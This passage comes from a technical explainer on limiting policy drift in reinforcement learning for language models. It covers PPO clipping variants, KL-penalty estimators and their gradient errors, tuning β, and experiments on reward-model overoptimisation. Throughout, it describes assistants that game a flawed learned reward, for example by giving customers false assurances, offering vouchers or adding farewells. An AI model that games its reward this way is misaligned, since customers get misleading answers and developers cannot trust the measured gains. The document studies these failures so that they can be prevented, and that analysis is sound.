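Raising the limit also doesn't help tokens that already have a high probability. In an example from *BandPO* (2026), the limit would let a token with a probability of 0.8 rise by 4.0, but it can rise by only 0.2 before reaching 1. *BandPO* proposes limits that depend on the token's probability. DCPO does too, and the share of tokens it clipped stayed steady at about a tenth of the share clipped by GRPO and DAPO. *SSPO* (2025) sets the clipping range using entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are.

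#### Replacing the ratio

CISPO, a successor to PPO, keeps the gradient for tokens outside the clipping range so that the policy can keep learning from rare but important ones. Qi and colleagues object that this abandons the limit on how far the policy may move. Their method, DPPO, keeps a limit but bases it on how far the policy's distribution has shifted. It excludes a token from the update when that shift is already too large and the token would increase it. To save memory, one version uses only the sampled token's probability and groups all other tokens together.

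*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that the limit in that version applies to the percentage-point change in the sampled token's probability. The table compares the three rules, using five percentage points as an example DPPO limit.

| Rule | Highest point for a token at 0.01% | Lowest point for a token at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO, ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.012% | 79.2% |
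| DAPO, ratio from 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.0128% | 79.2% |
| DPPO, change of at most 5 points | 5.01% | 94% |

DPPO protects established behaviour much better than PPO clipping does, but it lets a rare token become 500 times more likely in one update. In a test on competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter model, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO. In that setting, a rare token that leads to a higher reward usually leads to a correct answer. When the reward is learned from customers' reactions, such a token may lead to a shortcut instead, so a company would need to test DPPO on its own data before assuming that the advantage carries over.

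Researchers have not settled on how to design these limits. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position in a reply, even though changing the first word alters the context for every word after it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing clipping.

### Choosing the range and the number of passes

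For token-level clipping, ε = 0.2 is a reasonable starting point. In the original robot tests, 0.1 scored 0.76 and 0.3 scored 0.70, both slightly worse than 0.2 and far better than no limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo et al., 2024) explains that each batch produces only a small change if ε is too low, but that the direction of the change becomes unreliable if ε is too high, because the policy has moved outside the range the batch covers.

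A developer can also adjust the size of an update without changing ε, by letting PPO work out the update with a moderate ε and then multiplying the whole update by a chosen factor. In experiments, factors other than 1 improved results by 5–10% on two of three groups of control tasks and games. A factor below 1 would shrink every update, including the movement that clipping fails to prevent.

The number of passes over each batch matters at least as much as ε, since ratios grew with every pass in experiments by Sun and colleagues. After each pass, their method measures how far the policy has moved by averaging |r − 1| over a sample of the batch, and it starts a new batch if the average exceeds 0.25. Training with this rule and no clipping beat PPO on most of their robot tasks. Ordinary PPO also improved on several tasks when they added a similar rule based on KL divergence, which kept the ratios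 from growing too large.

A threshold of 0.25 would be far too loose for a chat assistant. When 95% of tokens have a probability above 0.9, most upward ratios cannot exceed 1.11, and an average deviation of 0.25 would mean the policy had changed drastically. A company would have to find its own threshold, for example by recording the average deviation in short runs checked by hand. Until then, one pass split into a few adjustments is the cautious choice. If updates are still too large, fewer adjustments or a lower learning rate will directly reduce how far the policy moves, while a smaller ε only removes the incentive for further movement sooner.

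#### Reading the clipped share

The share of tokens or replies that PPO clips is easy to record. The first measurement should come before any update, when the share ought to be zero. If it isn't, the serving and training programs are computing different probabilities for the same text, and narrowing ε would only discard more of the batch.

If the clipped share stays near 0% or near 100%, the clipping range may be on the wrong scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes both faults in GSPO. If a developer copies ε = 0.2 from PPO, almost nothing is clipped, because the averaged ratio never gets that far from 1. If the developer forgets to average over the length of the reply, nearly every reply is clipped and the gradient disappears. In token-level PPO, however, runs by Ahmadian and colleagues show that a clipped share below 5% can be healthy.

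When the share of clipped tokens rises during a run, the policy is moving further from each sampling policy than it did earlier. The learning rate may be too high for this stage of training, or the company may be taking too many gradient steps per batch. The policy may also have become less certain and be producing more rare tokens, whose ratios swing widely. Measuring the share separately for rare and common tokens would help distinguish these causes.

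A low or falling clipped share is no evidence against reward hacking. If an assistant gives a certain reply 2% of the time and a flawed reward multiplies that reply's probability by 1.05 in every update, the probability ratio stays well below the clipping limit of 1.2 and the clipped share stays at zero. After 79 updates, the assistant gives that reply 94% of the time.

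## How the KL penalty limits distance from the starting model

Clipping doesn't stop a reply's probability from climbing from 2% to 94% in small steps, because it measures change only from the policy at the start of each batch. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the starting model, and by the end of that climb the two are 3.5 nats apart. Lambert notes that developers often run PPO and GRPO with a single gradient step per batch. Clipping then never applies, so only the KL penalty has any effect.

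### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

average learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

where π is the policy and ρ the reference model. The coefficient β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a policy 3.5 nats from the reference model must earn an average learned reward 0.35 higher than the reference model's just to break even.

For any one conversation, a short derivation gives the best possible policy. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise, namely the average, over the policy's replies, of

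ln [ π(y) / ρ(y) ] − r(y) / β

where r(y) is the learned reward of reply y. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this expression compares π(y) with the product ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β). These products don't add up to 1, so one divides them by their sum, Z, to get a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the minimum is where the policy equals π*:

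π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as tilting the reference model towards high-reward replies. The double-charge example used the same formula, with the training time t in place of 1/β. The table repeats some rows from that example and adds the divergence from the launch version.

| β | Equivalent training time | Falsely assures | KL from launch version | Average learned reward | Average true value |
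|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.04 nats | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 7% | 0.15 nats | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 21% | 0.57 nats | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 68% | 2.24 nats | 1.68 | −0.37 |

In this idealised case, then, the policy follows the same path with or without the penalty, which only determines where on that path the policy stops. Zhu and colleagues derive general formulas for the divergence and the true reward as functions of β. In these formulas, the mismatch between the learned and true rewards determines whether and where quality peaks.

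*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how the policy stops changing under a similar idealised algorithm. The KL penalty pulls the log-odds of bad replies against good ones back towards their starting value, at a rate of β times the distance they have moved. In the double-charge example, the reward raises the log-odds of a false assurance against a solution by 1 per unit of training time. This upward push stays constant while the penalty's pull grows, so the log-odds level off at 1/β above their starting value. With β = 1, they cover 63% of that distance in one unit of training time and 95% in three.

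Stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment would give the same policy, but the penalty has the practical advantage of keeping the policy near the balance point if training continues. With a real language model, the two methods are only approximately equivalent, because all conversations share the same parameters and a run may end well short of the optimum.

The formula also shows how much protection a given β provides. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two replies by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose one reply scores 1, all others score 0, and the reference model gives the high-scoring reply once in a million conversations. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that reply 2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises this to 99.8%.

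With a KL penalty, two replies with equal learned rewards keep the same relative probability they had under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this when they trained models to continue a text in a certain style. They asked raters to judge only the style and used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A reward model that predicts votes also misses some qualities of a reply, and the penalty keeps the model close to the launch version on those qualities.

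### How training applies the charge

The log-ratio of a whole reply, ln(π/ρ), is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so training can penalize each token separately. After the policy writes a reply, the training program runs both models over it to get the probability each assigns to every token. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.1. The log-ratio is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.069. If the two probabilities were swapped, the log-ratio would be −0.69 and the policy would receive a bonus of 0.069.

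Developers apply the KL penalty in one of two places. In RLHF with PPO, they usually subtract it from the reward as a plain number, and the policy learns to avoid tokens with a large penalty in the same way it learns to avoid low-scoring replies. GRPO popularised adding the penalty to the loss instead, so that the training program differentiates it directly. This choice can change the penalty's effect.

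#### Estimating the divergence from one token

The log-ratio of a single sampled token is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. It can even be negative, which a true KL divergence never is (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). Two alternatives are in common use. The table shows all three for the token from the example. This requires assuming that the remaining tokens have the same relative shares in both models, so that they can be treated as a single token with a probability of 0.8 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model.

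| Estimator | Formula | Value if the policy samples the token | Value if it samples another | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (K1) | ln(π/ρ) | 0.693 | −0.118 | 0.044 |
| Squared (K2) | ½ × [ln(π/ρ)]² | 0.240 | 0.007 | 0.054 |
| Low-variance (K3) | ρ/π − 1 + ln(π/ρ) | 0.193 | 0.007 | 0.044 |

The true divergence is 0.044 nats, so K1 and K3 are right on average and K2 is about a fifth too high. K3 is K1 plus ρ/π − 1. Because ρ/π averages exactly 1 over the policy's own tokens, the added term changes single estimates but not their average. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring K3: it varies less and is never negative.

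Amini and colleagues propose computing the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position of the sampled reply. In the example, the result is 0.044 whichever token the policy wrote. When they trained models to write text with a particular sentiment, this method made training more stable and more often gave the best reward for a given divergence.

#### Estimates with the wrong gradient

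An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to the two ways the divergence depends on the policy. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each reply and how often each reply occurs. A program that differentiates the estimate accounts only for the change in log-ratios, because it treats the sampled replies as fixed.

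The next table shows the slope of each version of the penalty with respect to the token's logit, averaged over samples. Training moves the logit in the direction opposite to the slope, so the slope should be positive when the policy overuses the token and negative when it underuses it. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), in which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

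| Version | Slope, policy 0.2 and reference 0.1 | Slope, policy 0.1 and reference 0.2 | Training in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.130 | −0.073 | |
| K1 in the reward | 0.130 | −0.073 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.030 | 0.027 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | −0.100 | Stable |
| K2 in the loss | 0.130 | −0.073 | Not tested |

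Using K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average. In the first example, each unit increase in the token's logit raises its log-ratio by 0.8 and lowers every other token's by 0.2. The policy samples that token 20% of the time and other tokens 80% of the time, so the effects cancel and only noise remains. Raising β therefore makes training less stable without keeping the policy closer to the starting model.

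Using K3 in the reward is worse, because it has the wrong sign in the second example. K3 is never negative, so it penalizes a token that the policy already underuses, where K1 would increase the reward. The penalty makes the token even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference model. This may be why Shah and colleagues saw collapses at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

K3 in the loss is the version commonly used with GRPO. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice it has the gradient of the divergence in the reverse order, KL(ρ ‖ π). That still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but when there is also a reward to gain, the policy settles in a different place. Their formula for the new optimum is

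π(y) = β × ρ(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the double-charge example with β = 1, λ is 2.067 and the policy gives false assurances in 30% of conversations, whereas the intended penalty would have held them to 7%. At β = 0.5 the figures are 63% and 21%. The reversed divergence weights each reply by how often the reference model writes it. It therefore punishes the policy for dropping a common reply, but hardly for making a rare one common, which is how a shortcut spreads.

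Shah and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so they could not have observed this. They found that using K1 in the reward produced better models than using K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, one model's accuracy was 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. The other model gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

Each K3 row contains one of the two parts of the correct gradient, and the two add up to the right value (0.030 + 0.100 = 0.130, and 0.027 − 0.100 = −0.073). Putting K3 in both places therefore works when the replies come from the current policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes another fix, which multiplies K3 by the probability ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy. The gradient of that ratio supplies the missing part. According to the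 report, the uncorrected version fails most clearly for tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference model. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, K3 in the loss gives it a weight of −499, compared with −6.2 for the log-ratio.

K2 gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though its value is biased. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses it for language models that don't write one token at a time, and reports that training on Sudoku puzzles was stable and reached a higher reward with K2 than with K1 or K3.

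Even with the right estimator, a KL penalty in the loss can have another error. Tang and Munos point out that when this penalty is computed token by token, it ignores how one token affects the divergence of the tokens after it. If the shop's assistant opens with "Great news!", the opening may add little to the penalty but lead to a false assurance that the reference model would rarely write. When the penalty is part of the reward, the penalties on later tokens also count against the opening.

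### Choosing β

A published value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward and the placement of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's replies. With β = 0.1, training could then raise the odds of one reply over another that scored one standard deviation lower by at most a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

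The KL penalty also depends on reply length because it sums the divergence over tokens. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats for a reply of 200 tokens and 20 nats for one of 2,000. At β = 0.1, the penalty on the longer reply is 2.0, which exceeds the maximum reward if rewards range from 0 to 1. Training programs may record the divergence per token or per reply, so a logged value of 0.01 can be substantial if it is per token but is negligible if it is per reply.

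Developers usually choose β with a sweep, training the same model at several values and comparing the results. In the mathematics runs by Shah and colleagues, the lowest values gave the highest accuracy. This is expected when the reward is correct, because the penalty then mostly holds back improvement. In the double-charge example, the true value is highest at a β slightly above 1 and falls on either side. A company that trains on user signals therefore has to judge its sweep by something other than the learned reward, which rises every time β falls.

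The divergence is also worth watching as a sign of forgetting, a separate problem from reward hacking. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, closely predicted how much the model had forgotten of its older skills (R² = 0.96). These experiments put the original model first in the divergence, while the usual penalty puts it second.

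#### Letting a controller adjust β

Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

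One of their targets was 8 nats. If the measured divergence is 8.4 nats, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the largest possible step. At that rate β doubles in 35 updates. Steps this small keep one noisy measurement from changing β sharply, and their style-task runs had nearly 2,000 batches, which gave the controller ample time to correct a poor initial value.

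With a learned reward, a target has a drawback that a fixed β does not, because the controller also lowers β when the policy is closer to the reference model than the target distance. In the double-charge example, the best policy is 0.13 nats from the launch version. If the shop had set a target of 0.57 nats, the controller would cut β to move the policy out to that distance, and false assurances would reach 21%. A company that only wants an upper limit could let the controller raise β but never lower it below a chosen minimum.

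### Replacing the reference model with each release

The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from, but Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A company that continually updates its assistant may naturally choose the latest release. The divergence then resets to zero at the start of training for each new release, so the model can drift the full permitted distance again.

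Suppose the shop trains four releases in a row on the double-charge complaints, using each release as the reference model for the next. It keeps β at 1 and doesn't change the learned reward. Each round of training multiplies the odds by the same factors again, so the fourth release matches what a single run from the starting model would produce with β = 0.25.

| Release | Falsely assures | KL from previous release | KL from launch version | Average true value |
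|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.15 nats | 0.15 nats | 0.66 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.14 nats | 0.57 nats | 0.51 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.15 nats | 1.30 nats | 0.11 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.13 nats | 2.24 nats | −0.37 |

A developer who looked only at the third column would see four equally modest updates, but the distance from launch grows much faster than the sum of the steps. When the moves are in the same direction, the KL divergence increases roughly with the square of their number, so four releases of about 0.14 nats each leave the model about sixteen times that far from the launch version. At one release every five hours, the pace Cursor reports for its live training, the shop would reach that distance in less than a day.

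Resetting the reference model helps when the reward is reliable. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with a penalty and training without one. A fixed reference model also keeps penalizing the policy for real improvements, such as using a new refund procedure that the launch version was not trained on. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy, which lags behind the current policy. This limits how fast the policy moves but, like repeated resets, does not limit how far it can go.

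As a compromise, the shop could penalise the distance from a recent release while still recording the distance from the launch version. It could also make a release the new reference only after people have read a sample of its replies and approved the changes, because the penalty no longer counts any of those changes after a reset.

### What a shortcut costs

If a behaviour appears in a share q of the reference model's replies and a share p of the policy's, the divergence is at least

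p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The KL divergence equals this minimum if the policy changes only how often it shows the behaviour. Raising a reply's share from 2% to 100% produces a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.39 of reward, which can be enough to prevent this full increase if the shortcut earns little extra reward. Smaller increases are penalised much less, since raising the share from 2% to 10% produces a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

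The farewells at Meta required even less divergence. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline candidate to 2.8% in the version with the highest weight on hearts. Han and colleagues do not report a divergence, but putting these two shares into the formula gives a minimum of 0.017 nats per reply. This is the distance from the baseline candidate, which had itself moved away from the starting model. The real distance between the two versions must have been larger because the tone also changed, but the farewells alone would have used very little of an allowance of several nats.

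The penalty is far more effective against replies that the reference model would almost never write. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of tokens that a public reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that using it in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by only 0.026. With any β above about 0.002, the penalty would outweigh that gain. It gives no such protection against fluent shortcuts such as a voucher, a farewell or a false assurance, because the launch version already writes them occasionally.

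Averaging over conversations can also hide a large change. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply 2% of the time, and training raises this to 100% for the 2% of users who reward it, while leaving everyone else's replies unchanged. The divergence is 3.9 nats in those users' conversations but 0.08 nats averaged across all traffic. With a fixed β, the penalty in those conversations is still based on the full 3.9 nats, but the change would have little effect on a controller or dashboard that uses the average.

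By Pinsker's inequality, no behaviour's share of conversations can change by more than the square root of half the total divergence. At 0.02 nats, that limit is 10 percentage points, which is reassuring for common behaviours but much less so for rare harms. The same divergence would allow a harmful reply to go from 0.1% of conversations to 1.2%, a twelvefold increase.

The guarantee limits improvements as well as harm. In the double-charge example, the launch version mostly either solves the problem or recites the refund policy, for an average true value of 0.58. Turning half of the recitals into solutions would produce a divergence of 0.12 nats and raise the true value to 0.77. Turning about a fifth of them into false assurances would produce the same divergence but lower the true value to 0.46. A bound on total divergence allows both changes or neither, because divergence depends only on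 the probabilities of the replies, not on whether the customer got her money back.

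## How well the limits have worked in experiments

The KL penalty limits helpful and harmful changes alike, so only experiments can show whether it does more good than harm. The most direct test is to train one policy with the penalty and one without, then compare them on a measure other than the learned reward.

### A chatbot trained on logged conversations

Jaques and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 with their archive of 14,232 exchanges. Their reward combined seven measures that a program could compute from a conversation, with nearly equal weights: the sentiment of the user's message, whether sentiment improved over time, how often the user typed "ha", how many words the user wrote, how long the conversation lasted, how close in meaning the bot's reply was to the user's message, and whether the bot asked a question. The bot could earn the reward for asking a question without any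 reaction from the user, because half of it came from using a question word and half from using a question mark.

They then paid 90 workers to chat with the trained bots and rate them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35.

| Training method | KL penalty | Overall quality | Fluency | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (estimates the future reward of each next word) | No | 1.87 | 2.36 | 10.9 |
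| Q-learning with cautious estimates | No | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.1 |
| Q-learning restricted to words sampled from the starting model | No | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.6 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 2.38 | 3.24 | 14.0 |
| Q-learning with softer estimates | Yes | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.7 |
| The same, with several models averaged as the reference | Yes | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.4 |

The published total for the first bot is 11.9, but its five ratings add up to 10.9. By either figure, the bots trained with a KL penalty scored about three points higher, and more than a third of the average gain came from fluency. The first bot had learned to ask a question in every reply and to use all 30 tokens it was allowed. Its answer to a greeting began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting".

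The penalty prevented this nonsense, but the bots trained with it still shifted toward more polite, cheerful and supportive language, probably because users in the archive had responded well to it. They drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the starting model did, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to rewards that did not fully capture what makes a conversation good. The results fit the calculations in the previous section, where the penalty was large for text the reference model would hardly ever write and small for fluent text that exploits the reward.

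Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate bot on each reward, always with the KL penalty. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment had the highest total score, 15.4, followed by the bot rewarded only for asking questions, at 14.7. Asking questions evidently did little damage as long as the language stayed fluent. The bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0, which they attribute to the small number of votes. The margins of error are about 1.5 points either way, so the order is uncertain.

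This experiment used logged conversations and human judges, but it probably overstates how much the penalty would help a modern assistant. The bots learned only from the archive, so the penalty also protected them from overestimating replies that the archive didn't contain. An assistant that writes and scores fresh replies during training needs that protection less. The bots were also small recurrent networks, and even the best scored below 3 out of 7 for quality. Jaques and colleagues did not use PPO, so their experiment didn't test clipping.

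### Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for people

Tracking the true reward during training takes far more human ratings than researchers can afford to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised against a smaller model's score and recorded how the large model's score changed.

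They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

true reward (best-of-n) = d × (a − b × d)

true reward (PPO) = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues set the true reward to zero at the start. They chose the best-of-n curve from results with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). They warn that the PPO curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

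For PPO, the true reward peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, with a true reward of 1.36. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the true reward there rises to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can let a policy move much further before its true reward starts to fall.

In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed in the PPO runs. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A company with a few hundred votes may therefore have too little data for a useful reward model, however long it trains. Policy size made less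 difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues connect a and b with two kinds of reward error. The first is random noise. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25, then 80% of any rise in the learned reward is real. The other 20% comes from selecting replies whose scores the noise happened to raise. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but never makes the true reward fall. The second kind appears when the policy writes replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to this second kind.

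#### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. For a given distance moved by the policy, the true reward was the same whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle earlier, at a true reward that an unpenalised run had also reached during training. They conclude that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, but say the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

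This agrees with the idealised calculation for the double-charge complaints, in which the penalty only determined where on the path the policy stopped. But at the same divergence, penalised runs had a higher learned reward than unpenalised runs without a higher true reward. A company that compared the runs by learned reward would wrongly conclude that the penalty had produced a better assistant.

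Clipping may have had some of the effect usually expected of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the starting model. This indirect effect seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why. They did not vary the clipping range, so the observation needs further testing.

The experiment treated the large reward model as correct by definition, which is its main weakness as a guide for a company training on chat logs. The errors in the shop's logs include customers' own votes for vouchers and false assurances. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people want. Their curves may therefore be too optimistic for rewards learned from user signals.

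### Later tests of the curve

Gao's curve for PPO also describes methods that train directly on comparisons without a reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. Gao's curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in its square root fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall in true reward more firmly than the exact formula. Correcting the objective for reply length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

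#### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible replies are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × K) and gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM))

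where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given request. The first bound holds however good the reward model is. At 2 nats the true reward can rise by at most two standard deviations, and at 8 nats by at most four. The second bound reflects how little a limited number of comparisons reveals about which replies are best.

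The smaller bound limits the gain, so extra divergence stops helping once K exceeds roughly ln(pM). If p were 1, this threshold would be 9.2 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 nats for a million. Collecting a hundred times as much data would therefore raise the bound on the gain by only about a fifth.

To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward grew almost exactly in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97–99% of the variation in the best true reward when the labels were free of noise. A straight line in M explained only about half. The plain logarithm of M often fitted nearly as well as the square root, and sometimes slightly better when the labels were noisy, so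 it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows the square root.

These divergence budgets are not a reliable guide for a PPO run. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from a pool of 8,192 per prompt and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they advise against comparing the two methods by KL divergence.

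#### PPO and GRPO on dialogue prompts

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from conversations with an assistant. They trained it against a learned reward model and checked it with a separate, larger one. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. None of the runs had a KL penalty in its objective.

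The score from the separate model peaked at 1.20 above its starting value with PPO, at a distance of 27 nats from the starting policy, and at 1.27 above with GRPO, at 39 nats. As the policies moved further, the learned reward and the separate score diverged. Both algorithms use clipping, so clipping alone did not prevent this.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that reached 1.43. It gives a bonus to replies that score well but that the policy rarely writes, which discourages the policy from relying on a single favoured reply. The bonus increases with the KL divergence from the starting model. The method uses this divergence to judge how much to distrust the reward, and doesn't directly penalize the policy for diverging.

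Five other published remedies, including averaging several reward models, peaked between 0.79 and 1.00, below ordinary PPO. That ranking depends on comparing each method at its peak. A company can stop training at the peak only if it can reliably measure the true objective. Otherwise, it might prefer a method with a lower peak and a slower decline.

### An ordinary and a pessimistic reward model

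How much a KL penalty helps also depends on the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, compared training with and without the penalty on two versions of the same reward model. One was an ordinary model trained on human comparisons of summaries, and the other had a second stage of training designed to remove scores that were too high.

In that second stage, a language model writes up to 64 summaries of a text, and the program selects the one that the reward model scores highest. The reward model is then trained to lower this summary's score relative to the score of a summary by a reference model, with a penalty if it stops predicting the human comparisons. A summary therefore keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it, and repeating the step finds and lowers the next unsupported score.

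Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. A language model judged how often each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

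The model had a win rate of 25.6% before reinforcement learning. With the ordinary reward model, training clearly improved the policy when it included the KL penalty and made it far worse when it did not. PPO's clipping did not prevent the collapse here either.

With the pessimistic reward model, the KL penalty lowered the win rate by 4.8 points. The best policy was 114 nats from the reference model, more than ten times as far as the successful policy trained on the ordinary reward. A large divergence is therefore a warning sign that the reward model may be unreliable, but it doesn't necessarily mean the policy has become worse.

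The evidence that the penalty helped the ordinary model, a gap of 33 points, is much stronger than the evidence that it hurt the pessimistic one. The two best policies, at 40.2% and 40.8%, are practically level. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method without a penalty beat PPO with a penalty and an ordinary reward by 98.3 to 91.8. All the models in these tests had about a billion parameters.

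Pessimism solves only part of the problem for a company with chat logs. It can lower the score of a reply with a dozen apologies if no logged reaction supports that score. But if the logs show that customers prefer vouchers to traces, the voucher's high score fits the data, and nothing in the second stage of training would lower it.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

In theory, a learned reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this for rewards with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. Extreme scores are rare, but they are so high that a policy can greatly raise its average score by making them slightly more common, which barely increases the divergence.

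Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Training raises this chance to 1/t for one chosen value of t and leaves the policy otherwise unchanged. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, an alternative to KL divergence explained below.

| Score t | Share above t at the start | Share above t after training | Gain in average learned reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
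| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 0.37 nats | 9.8 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 nats | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 nats | 1,000 |
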